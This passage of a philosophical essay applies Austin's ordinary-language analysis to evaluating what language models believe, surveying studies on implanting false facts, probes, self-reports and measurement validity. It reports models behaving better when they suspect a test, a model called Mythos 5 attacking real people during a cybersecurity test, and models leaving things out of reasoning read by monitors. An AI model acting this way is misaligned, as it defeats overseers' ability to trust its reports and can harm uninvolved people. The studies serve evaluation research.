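The researchers tried three ways of implanting each fact. They put it in the prompt, with a persuasive description of a world in which it was true. They edited the parts of the model associated with the fact's subject. They also trained the model further on tens of thousands of artificial articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true.

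The researchers also tested whether models applied a false fact in tasks that depended on it indirectly. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Models given this fact had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Models with the fact in their prompt and models trained on the documents often used it, but edited models mostly didn't. These tasks test inference better than MASK's related questions because the model has to work out for itself that the oven temperature matters.

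Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the beliefs held up when challenged. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer according to what they actually believed. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Models trained on the documents usually kept the fact and defended it, unless it was absurd, while models that had it only in their prompt often abandoned it. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference, and one considered that many people bake at 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

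This persistence is ambiguous evidence of belief. If a model drops a claim as soon as someone asks what it really thinks, it probably never believed the claim. But people often change their minds when shown a contradiction in their beliefs, even though they believed what they said before. It would be more informative to check whether a model that gave up 450°F in a debate also corrected its oven code, as someone who had really changed their mind would.

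The strangest results came from training models on obvious errors. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. If a student did this, her teacher would probably say that she was using the formula without believing it. The model's use of the law in one setting isn't enough to show belief, because ordinary speakers look for consistency across settings.

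In a follow-up study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to treat any claim between certain tags in its prompt as something it already knew. They use "believes" to mean only "behaves as if it does", and they counted an answer as showing belief if it relied on the claim without mentioning the tags or the prompt. On simple questions about claims left out of training, the model's answers met this test 9 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent after training on 10,000 other claims. When challenged, the model dropped these beliefs more often than models dropped beliefs implanted by training on one fact at a time.

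Sutradhar and Roger's rule about the prompt is stricter than ordinary usage. Someone who believes that a train leaves at 11.40 may add that they read it in the timetable, which is a good answer to "Why do you believe that?" Sutradhar and Roger made the rule because a model that cites the prompt may only be following instructions. They also rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning where they came from. Its scores rose, but they warn that training a model on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

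### Looking inside the model

Since a model can learn to behave as if it believed something, some researchers also examine its internal activity. Slocum and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as truth from that activity. They trained the probes on ordinary true and false statements and then applied them to the implanted facts. For facts implanted through either the prompt or training documents, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except where the false claim was absurd.

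Stricter probes, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, could identify most of the falsehoods. They failed on the most plausible ones implanted through training documents, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehood. For example, the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe might pick up traces of that. People can also remember being surprised by a fact and still believe it completely.

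Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for beliefs inside models. They define a belief as an internal representation that forms in response to a prompt and guides the answer, whether or not the model holds it to be true. They were testing for one item on a list of possible signs of consciousness in machines, though they stress that passing the test wouldn't prove that a model is conscious.

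In a typical trial, the researchers told a model that the capital of France was New York, then asked it for the capital. While the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, they counted that state as containing Paris. They did the same for New York, then subtracted New York's share of the states from Paris's. A positive result meant that more states contained the true answer than the false one. The table gives the median difference over 300 such questions.

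| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
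| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The representations shifted further toward the false answer when it came from a better source, as one would expect if they worked like beliefs. They also affected what the models did. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the representation of the answer that a model hadn't chosen, the balance between the two answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. These figures count any shift in that direction, whether or not the model changed its answer. Models could also report better than chance whether one of their own representations was weak, middling or strong. They were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

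The study tests how evidence affects a belief and how the belief then affects an answer, by intervening as well as observing. It deliberately leaves out taking something to be true, which most people would regard as the main part of believing it. The effect of instructions shows why this omission matters. In Gemma, replacing an instruction to trust its own knowledge with one to trust the user shifted the balance by 0.48, while changing the source from Reddit to the encyclopaedia shifted it by only 0.18. An accountant whose boss orders her to use a wrong figure will keep it in mind and write it in the report, so the figure guides what she does even though she doesn't believe it.

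## How much weight does a model's own "I know" or "I believe" carry?

The simplest way to find out whether the accountant believes the figure is to ask her when her boss is out of the room. Austin ended "Other Minds" by asking why people accept answers like hers. His main example was anger, though he also applied the point to belief.

### The man can speak

Austin compared being angry to having mumps. Each is a whole pattern, which for anger includes an occasion, symptoms such as pallor, a feeling, and a display such as shouting. Someone who has seen part of the pattern can often know that a man is angry, much as they might recognise a goldfinch, except that the man can also say how he feels. Austin held that the man's statement has "a unique place" among the facts of the case. Listeners normally accept it without question. They needn't if it conflicts with everything else they have seen,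 but they feel uneasy about rejecting it unless he is a habitual liar or has an obvious reason to lie.

An observer infers a man's anger from a sign such as pallor. Austin denied that people treat the man's statement that he is angry mainly as a sign, though they can do so "secondarily and artificially". A doctor who asks a patient where it hurts usually just accepts the answer. If she also notices that his speech is slurred, she is treating the same words as a symptom.

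Austin thought that believing other people is an essential part of communicating, as basic as making promises or playing competitive games. Courts and historians can work out rules for accepting testimony, but the practice as a whole has no further justification. One could defend believing the man's reports of his feelings by saying that he has usually been right about things others can check, or that having those feelings is the easiest explanation of his behaviour. Austin called such replies "dangerous and unhelpful" because they encourage a sceptic to ask how anyone knows that there is a mind behind the words. As with any witness, a listener needs a concrete reason to doubt him, such as a suspicion of deceit that makes sense in the circumstances and that somebody could look into.

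Austin then imagined a man who acts all his life as if he holds some pointless belief, but leaves a note in his private diary that he never believed it. Suppose he seemed to believe that ladders bring bad luck, and for fifty years he crossed the road to avoid them and warned his children to do the same. His conduct is strong evidence that he believed it, but he had no obvious reason to lie in his diary. Austin said that we probably "should not know what to say" about such a case. We ordinarily judge what people believe by both what they do and what they say about themselves, and we have no rule for a conflict this complete. Evaluators who always favor conduct, or always favor the self-report, are adding a rule that ordinary usage doesn't contain.

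### What carries over to a model

The reasons for trusting a person's self-report apply less well to a language model's, but users often accept both. If a chatbot's reply about a train time includes "I'm not sure", most people will check the timetable without wondering whether the chatbot is really unsure.

People and language models learn to talk about themselves differently. Austin pointed out that people learn to say "I am angry" partly from others who have watched them and told them "You are angry". A parent looks at the child before saying this, so the correction depends on the child's state. Developers also train models to talk about themselves, but they can reward a modest tone without checking whether the model was uncertain. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), such training made a difference of 1.4 to 2.5 points, on a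 nine-point scale, to how confident three models said they were, and it affected how often they answered "I don't know". If the title is right, the beliefs changed along with the reports, so the new reports could be sincere. But a developer could also train a model to say that it has no beliefs without changing the rest of its behaviour.

It is also unclear who is responsible for what a model says it knows. The colleague who said she knew the time of the last train vouched for it, and if you miss the train because she was wrong, she can apologise and take more care in future. A chatbot can apologise too, but it may have no record of the complaint the next day. Its developer might accept responsibility for the product in general without vouching for any particular answer, just as a thermometer's maker doesn't vouch for any particular reading.

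Finally, Austin noted that people have a working knowledge of when others tend to deceive, what tempts them to, and how far they can keep it up. Evaluators are only beginning to gather this knowledge about models, so it is reasonable for them to look for corroboration, as a court would with an unfamiliar witness.

### Betting against one's own forecast

We can check a report by seeing whether the speaker acts on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models this way on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They asked each model for a probability and also calculated one from how much more likely it was to answer "T" than "F". They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it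 to bet in line with its beliefs.

Someone who thinks an event is 60 per cent likely should bet on it if the market puts it at 40 per cent. No model bet in line with its own forecast more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT-4o models often bet against theirs in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple events like a fair coin toss, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle.

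The experiment is flawed because the prompt also told the models that the market was fair. A forecaster who trusts the market will move her estimate towards its price. If she moves part of the way, she should still bet on the side her original estimate favoured. If she moves all the way, she has no reason to prefer either side, and her bets may look random. But the models' bets weren't random, since they mostly stayed on the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the rule for valuing winnings. Something other than the stated forecast was influencing them, perhaps a habit of backing the favourite.

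Pal and colleagues also tested whether models revised their beliefs sensibly. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of diabetes, then sees new measurements that it considers four times as likely in someone with diabetes as in someone without. The odds should rise from 3:7 to 12:7, or a probability of about 63 per cent. The models' revised probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of up to 30 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the revised probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the original one.

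In another test, the researchers told each model that its answer was incorrect. Austin thought a speaker could dismiss this kind of objection, since it names nothing specific. A consistent model should at least hold on to its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means it always does, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, which means it gave way more readily when it was surer. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the models' answers, so the scores don't show whether the models would have *said* they were sure.

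All seven models are now well behind the best models, and the results depended on the task even at the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to take on paid contracts, and their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

A model can also act on its stated belief and be badly wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a game with hidden information in which one model made 62 captures with high stated confidence, and only 1 was correct. Its confidence was a poor indicator of what was on the board, but might still have accurately reflected what it believed. So evaluators who want to rely on a model's "I know" must check it against the facts as well as against what the model does.

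### Knowing more than one says

It is difficult to compare what a model says with what it does when its preferences are unknown, since two doctors who agree on the odds may still decide differently if their preferences differ. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that allows for this. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis, with the option to decline. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, and children with a fever or persistent crying.

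Their first requirement is that the stated probability should contain everything the model's decisions reveal about the patient. Imagine 100 patients, each of whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 turn out to be ill, the rate is 30 per cent in both groups, so the diagnoses add nothing to the number. But suppose that 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 are ill. The rate is still 30 per cent overall, so the model's number looks accurate. Yet its diagnoses separate sicker patients from healthier ones, which its number doesn't, so it seems to know more than it says. In symbols, the action *a* must be independent of the patient's true state *θ* once the stated probability *p* is fixed:

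*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*

A model that picked both its probabilities and its diagnoses at random would meet the first requirement, so Yamin and colleagues add a second. As the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices must shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill.

They tested two settings of GPT-5, along with DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on all four kinds of case. All 16 combinations failed the first requirement, but mostly by a small margin. Using the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15 per cent for Llama. On the second requirement, nine combinations clearly passed, one failed, and six were borderline.

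A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model is withholding something, since it may sincerely report slightly different beliefs in different conversations. Separate conversations do have the advantage that the model can make its decision without first being asked for a forecast. Asking people for a forecast can change what they do next.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both requirements, its behavior in the cases tested could be that of a roughly rational agent who really held the stated belief. They describe this as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it. A model that deliberately gave false numbers and chose its diagnoses to match would also pass. Still, the small gaps for the stronger models agree with Smolin and Wilder's later finding that stated probabilities measure belief fairly well in highly capable models.

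### Whether models understand "I believe"

A self-report is useful only if the speaker uses the words as listeners do. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. One of its tasks has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, because the user has just stated the belief. In the published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent when X was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

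These questions are about the user's beliefs, so a low score doesn't show that a model misreports its own beliefs. The models often seem to have answered by checking whether X was true. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people normally answer questions about their own beliefs this way. If someone asks the pupil whether she believes that the canal opened in 1869, she thinks about the canal, not about herself. This method goes wrong only when the question is about someone else's beliefs.

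In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this task with ten newer models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The table shows how much more accurate the models were, on average, when the claim was true than when it was false.

| The user's words | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that…" | +50 |
| "I am certain that…" | +49 |
| "I believe that…" | +28 |
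| "I seriously doubt that…" | −14 |

Telling models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent for "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37 per cent. Most of the mistakes therefore came from misunderstanding the question, not from an inability to keep track of what someone believes. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, which may do better.

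Part of the gap for "vaguely remember" may reflect correct usage. "Remember" is usually factive, like "know", so if the canal didn't open in 1859, someone who says she vaguely remembers it opening then only seems to remember it. A model that answers "no" therefore has some justification. "No" would also be the right answer to "I know that it opened in 1859. Do I know that?" An evaluator who used the same answer key for "know" and "believe" would penalise correct usage. However, "certain" isn't factive, and its gap is almost as large.

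If one verb can change a model's answer about what the user believes, it could also change the model's answer about itself. Evaluators should therefore word their questions about the model itself in several ways, as they do when testing whether a model knows a date.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute examines new models before their release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a weakening in several properties that help overseers keep track of what models are doing. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

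A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving any differently, just as some people drive in a driving test exactly as they always do. Anthropic, the model's developer, reported that in 43 per cent of the transcripts in one audit, a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had affected a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little idea of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

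*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that offered an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. The comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

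By Austin's standard, the mere possibility that a model is pretending is no reason to distrust it. The change from 34 to 7 per cent does provide a reason, because it shows when the model behaves better than usual and which kind of behaviour changes. If the model says during a test that it wouldn't take such a shortcut, evaluators have a concrete reason to doubt it. They have no such reason to doubt its answer about the Suez Canal, since suspecting a test gives it no evident motive to get the date wrong. "I don't know" is harder to judge when the question is about something dangerous, such as how to make a poison, because ignorance might then look like the safer answer. Awareness of a test therefore justifies distrust of a report only when one answer would look better than another.

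An incident at AISI in July 2026 resembles Austin's story of the diary. During a cybersecurity test, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model's written reasoning frequently described the targets as part of the simulation, on grounds that the researchers judged invalid. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its direct answers suggest that it believed the targets were real, but its reasoning suggests that it didn't. The attacks don't settle which it believed, since it might have attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt or because it gave little weight to the harm.

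A model's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of what it thinks. The man's diary carries weight because he seems to have written it for nobody else, whereas developers routinely have other programs read a model's reasoning to check for misconduct. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. A thought missing from the written reasoning may therefore still have affected what the model did.

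Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This recommendation is sensible for preventing harm, but it doesn't settle what the model believed.

### When a report can serve as a measurement

People check a thermometer against ice and boiling water, then rely on it between those temperatures. A model's report that it knows or believes something can be useful in the same way, even if nobody is entitled to take its word as they would a friend's.

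Suppose a hospital wants to use a model's stated probabilities of kidney disease to decide which patients a specialist should see first. Staff can begin by defining the terms the model will use, as the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does when it defines "likely" as a chance of 60 to 70 per cent. They can then ask about the same patients in different wordings and fresh conversations, and check whether the answers predict the model's decisions about who needs a test. If so, the answers are a reasonable measure of how strongly the model believes that such a patient is ill. To use the answers as evidence about the patients, staff must also compare them with later diagnoses. They should repeat the checks whenever the developer retrains the model, because training can change its answers.

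These checks don't work for every question. A model's answer to "Would you take a shortcut if nobody were watching?" is poor evidence if the model can guess which answer the evaluator hopes for, and its behavior during the test may be no more informative. Evaluators would learn more by giving it a chance to take a shortcut in a setting it can't tell from ordinary use, if they can create one. The answer to "Do you have beliefs?" is even weaker evidence, because a developer can train a model to say yes or no, and there is no agreed set of decisions to compare the answer with.

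## Where does ordinary usage stop guiding the design of an evaluation?

An evaluator may have collected every answer and decision that could bear on whether a model believes something, and still not know what to call the result. Austin thought this could happen even with a word like "cat". In *The Meaning of a Word*, he imagines living in harmony with a cat for four years, until it delivers a bitter speech of denunciation. People don't call something that makes speeches a real cat, but they also don't say "not a real cat" of something that has behaved like one for four years. Austin therefore rejected the idea that it must be one or the other and we just can't tell which. Both descriptions are suited to other situations, and the best anyone can do is describe at length what happened.

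Austin's goldfinch example in "Other Minds" raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone has taken every reasonable precaution to make sure that a bird is a real goldfinch, and it then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin held that this wouldn't show that the person had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. The onlookers wouldn't know what to say, and might have to revise their ideas about goldfinches.

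People learn words in everyday surroundings, where some features always occur together. Everything they have met that takes up space also has a shape, so they have never learned how to describe something that takes up space but has no shape. The rules for using these words don't forbid such a description or give it a meaning.

In "A Plea for Excuses", Austin argued that everyday distinctions deserve respect because many generations have found them useful. But those generations were mostly concerned with practical life and had no microscopes, so he concluded that ordinary language is "not the last word". People can add to it or replace it anywhere, as long as they remember that "it *is* the first word".

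### Words with no rule for the case

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of words "open texture" in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019) that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

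Open texture differs from vagueness. People can make the vague word "tall" precise by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. They can't remove open texture this way, because they don't know which surprises to prepare for. The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example is "mother", which was clear enough while the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. Once they could be different women, it became fruitless to ask which was the *real* mother.

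Shapiro and Roberts observe that a word's open texture can become evident when something speakers took for granted stops being true. Speakers can then decide whether the word covers the new cases, let it have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". When people say that someone knows something, they usually assume that the abilities involved go together and that there is a single knower with a single memory, but neither assumption is safe for language models.

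*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann's account doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what anyone can find out. Evaluators need to separate these questions, as Malcolm did with the fox and the wolf.

Someone might also reply that knowledge is a natural kind, a category that scientists discover, like gold. Research could then show whether models have knowledge, whatever speakers are inclined to say. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether nature has such ready-made divisions, but they point out that people classify things according to their purposes, as when cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges.

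### When abilities come apart

If a pupil can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, her teacher will assume that she can also recognise and complete one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. The paper names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

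The argument begins with why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. Let *F*<sub>h</sub> be the set of all the ways people might interpret a concept, and let *f*\* be the correct one. A set of questions is a "keystone" if *f*\* is the only member of *F*<sub>h</sub> that answers all of them correctly, and the set contains no more questions than it needs. A person who passes must therefore have understood the concept. But a model that misinterprets the concept in a way outside *F*<sub>h</sub> may pass without understanding it.

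Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts whose definitions they had got right. When asked whether something was an example of a concept, the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one.

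These failures would be stranger if people who could define the concepts rarely made them. Mancoridis and colleagues use selected examples to argue that people rarely do, but they did not test a group of people on the same tasks. Their claim is plausible for rhyme, but many economics students can define Pareto optimality and still misjudge a case of it.

In another of their tests, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and were then asked separately which it was. GPT-4o's answer conflicted with what it had set out to produce about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Since R1 was roughly as bad as the others at using the concepts, some of its mistakes may have come from consistent misunderstandings, which people have too.

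All these models are now old, but later studies have found similar gaps, some of which people have too. When models in *CNeo-Bench* (2026) could describe a new Chinese word, they still failed to restore the form it came from in 24.2 to 54.1 per cent of cases. Similarly, most English speakers can say what a laser is, but far fewer can say what the letters stand for.

*KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models in Korean on sets of questions that required applying the same knowledge in increasingly difficult ways. None did better at the third level than at the second. Even when the prompt supplied the knowledge, they got only 62.7 to 94.3 per cent of the third-level questions right. Austin described this sort of failure in people, who may know how to solve quadratic equations and have all the facts about some pipes and cisterns, yet conclude that the job needs three and a half men. Ordinary speakers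 would say that such people had the knowledge they needed but misapplied it.

The results in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) are harder to describe in everyday terms. The paper tests whether models can recognise a character's mental state and then use it to predict or judge what the character does. For example, a model might be asked whether a shopper knows that the biscuits in a sealed tin are mouldy, and then whether she will pay for them. A Llama model got 99.4 per cent of the first kind of question right, but only 27.5 per cent of the second. If a person answered like this, we would wonder whether they had understood the first question. Extra context or further training closed part of the gap.

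The conditions of a test can also create or remove a gap between two scores. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing than at judging on one kind of problem. When it could reason first, its listing score rose from 0.673 to 0.976, and the gap almost disappeared. An evaluator who tested it only with reasoning switched off would have concluded that it was worse at listing than at judging, when it just needed time to reason.

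Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, propose an explanation for such gaps. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for the next day's jurors. Some notes are expert and others are superficial, but the jury must return one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a model's answer. A model may therefore reach a good answer by a poor method, or give a bad answer because other mechanisms overrode a sound method. They acknowledge that the human brain also does many things at once, but people's abilities still tend to go together.

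If a model can define a rhyme scheme and judge a rhyme but cannot complete a poem, the evaluator should report exactly that. Austin recommended this kind of long description for the cat, and it is more useful than a verdict on whether the model "knows what ABAB means".

### One model, many conversations

"The model believes that the patient is ill" sounds as if it has an obvious subject, but several things could be the believer. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post about the philosopher David Chalmers, lists four candidates that he considers:

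- the model itself, meaning the trained system that all its users share
- the hardware that runs it
- a "virtual instance", a running copy that may be spread over several machines
- a thread, the sequence of processing that makes up one conversation.

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. There is a good case against hardware, because a company's computers can handle many conversations at once and can pass a conversation from one machine to another. If the machine were the believer, a user might start talking to a different believer in mid-sentence without noticing.

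The shared model is a better candidate for the believer, but it would have to hold many contradictory beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning suggests that a model can reach different beliefs about the same patient in different runs. If each conversation is a separate believer, no single believer has to hold all of these conflicting beliefs. It also seems right to say that the conversation, rather than the shared model, knows that a user's train leaves at 11.40 if she mentioned it a few minutes ago and no other conversation has access to it.

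A model can give the Suez Canal's opening date in any new conversation, so it is more natural to say that the model knows the date than that each conversation creates a separate knower. Personas complicate this, because a prompt can make the model play a character who gets the date wrong. If the model gives the right date as soon as the user ends the game, the character's mistake is weak evidence about what the model knows.

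Evaluators have to decide which conversations to count, so they can't skip the question of where to locate the speaker. The blog post calls that question a dead end, which it may be for someone who wants a single answer. To test what the model retains from training, evaluators should ask in many new conversations and combine the results. To test what it has picked up from a user, they must stay in the same conversation. Suppose a model says in 70 of 100 new conversations that a patient is probably ill, and in the other 30 that she probably isn't. Reporting those counts wouldn't mislead readers, but saying that the model believes she is ill, or that it doesn't believe this, would.

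People sometimes face this problem with organisations. If one ward's notes record a patient's penicillin allergy and another ward's don't, her family may say that the hospital knew, while the manager may say that the second ward didn't. They can agree about everything that happened, and the important fact for the patient is which ward was treating her.

### One pass mark for many purposes

In everyday life, the standard for knowing something changes with the purpose, as it does between the quiz player and the historian. A published test usually has one pass mark for everyone. A simple calculation shows how far apart the appropriate marks can be. Suppose that relying on a right answer brings a benefit *b*, relying on a wrong one does harm *c*, and the answer has a chance *p* of being right. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if:

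*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong answer in a quiz loses as many points as a right one gains, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, that chance must be above 99 per cent. The same model, right 90 per cent of the time, is therefore good enough for the quiz but not for choosing doses.

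Austin noted that courts must reach a fairly black or white decision, fit each case under an established heading and follow precedent, so they stretch ordinary words or give them technical senses. He thought that philosophers could learn a great deal from the law, but shouldn't assume that a court's use of a word was the ordinary one. Nor should we assume that a benchmark uses "knows" in its ordinary sense.

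Evaluators can't settle the pass mark by running more tests either. The claim that a model gives the right year however people word the question covers an unlimited number of wordings. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in *Testability and Meaning* that observations can never completely verify such a claim. They can only confirm it to some degree, and when to accept it is a practical decision. Evaluators can make that decision easier to check by publishing the underlying results, so that the hospital and the quiz company can each apply their own mark.

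A pass mark can deal with vagueness, as a cutoff of 1.835 metres does for "tall", but not with open texture. If a model defines a concept perfectly but can't use it, lowering the pass mark from nine correct answers out of ten to eight won't settle how to describe the model.

### What measurement theory adds

Long before there were language models, psychologists had to justify tests of things they couldn't see. One of their methods is to compare tests. Tests meant to measure the same property should agree (*convergent validity*), and tests meant to measure different properties shouldn't agree too closely (*discriminant validity*).

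Suppose an evaluator gives 60 models a multiple-choice history test, a multiple-choice chemistry test, and the task of finding historical errors in novels. Scores on the history test have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on the chemistry test, but only 0.3 with scores on the error-finding task. The history test seems to measure mainly how good a model is at multiple-choice tests.

Another possible explanation is size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better in a primary school, but only because they are older. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract "capabilities" from benchmark scores, they often get little more than a measure of size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities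 and capabilities influence scores, with some allowance for measurement error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the method psychologists use, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the method computer scientists use. This is evidence that the extracted capabilities are useful summaries, though calling one of them "reasoning" still requires an argument.

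Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, says that such an argument should come from a nomological network, which is a web of predicted relations between a construct, other constructs and things people can observe. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. A network for knowing when the canal opened might predict that a model will give the same answer when the question is reworded, reject 1859 and correct the novelist's chapter. It might also predict that a similar model trained on text without any trace of the date will do none of these things. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the web, and each successful prediction supports both the web and the test.

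Freiesleben compares this with two other accounts of validity. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for models, because researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow skills or concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of the scores. Freiesleben thinks their approach leaves it too unclear what the test measures.

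Borsboom objects that few psychological terms, if any, have a network detailed enough to pick out just one property. Freiesleben replies that it is hard to get the same people to take many tests, but easy to give a model thousands, which would allow much richer networks. He recommends starting with theories of human abilities. Those theories predict that abilities occur together as they do in humans. If a model doesn't fit this pattern, the evaluator must decide whether it lacks the ability or the network is wrong for models. Freiesleben allows that the right network for models may be different, but there is less reason to use the same word for the ability as the network moves further from the human one.

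In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot's arm would show zero, but nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Personality tests can mislead in a similar way. They often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second. Its average is 3, close to a typical human score, even though it has only repeated the same answer.

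Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check for *measurement invariance*, which means that people and models with the same amount of a property have the same chances of getting each score. A common way to describe the score on one question is:

*X*<sub>i</sub> = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *λ*<sub>i</sub> × *ξ* + *ε*<sub>i</sub>

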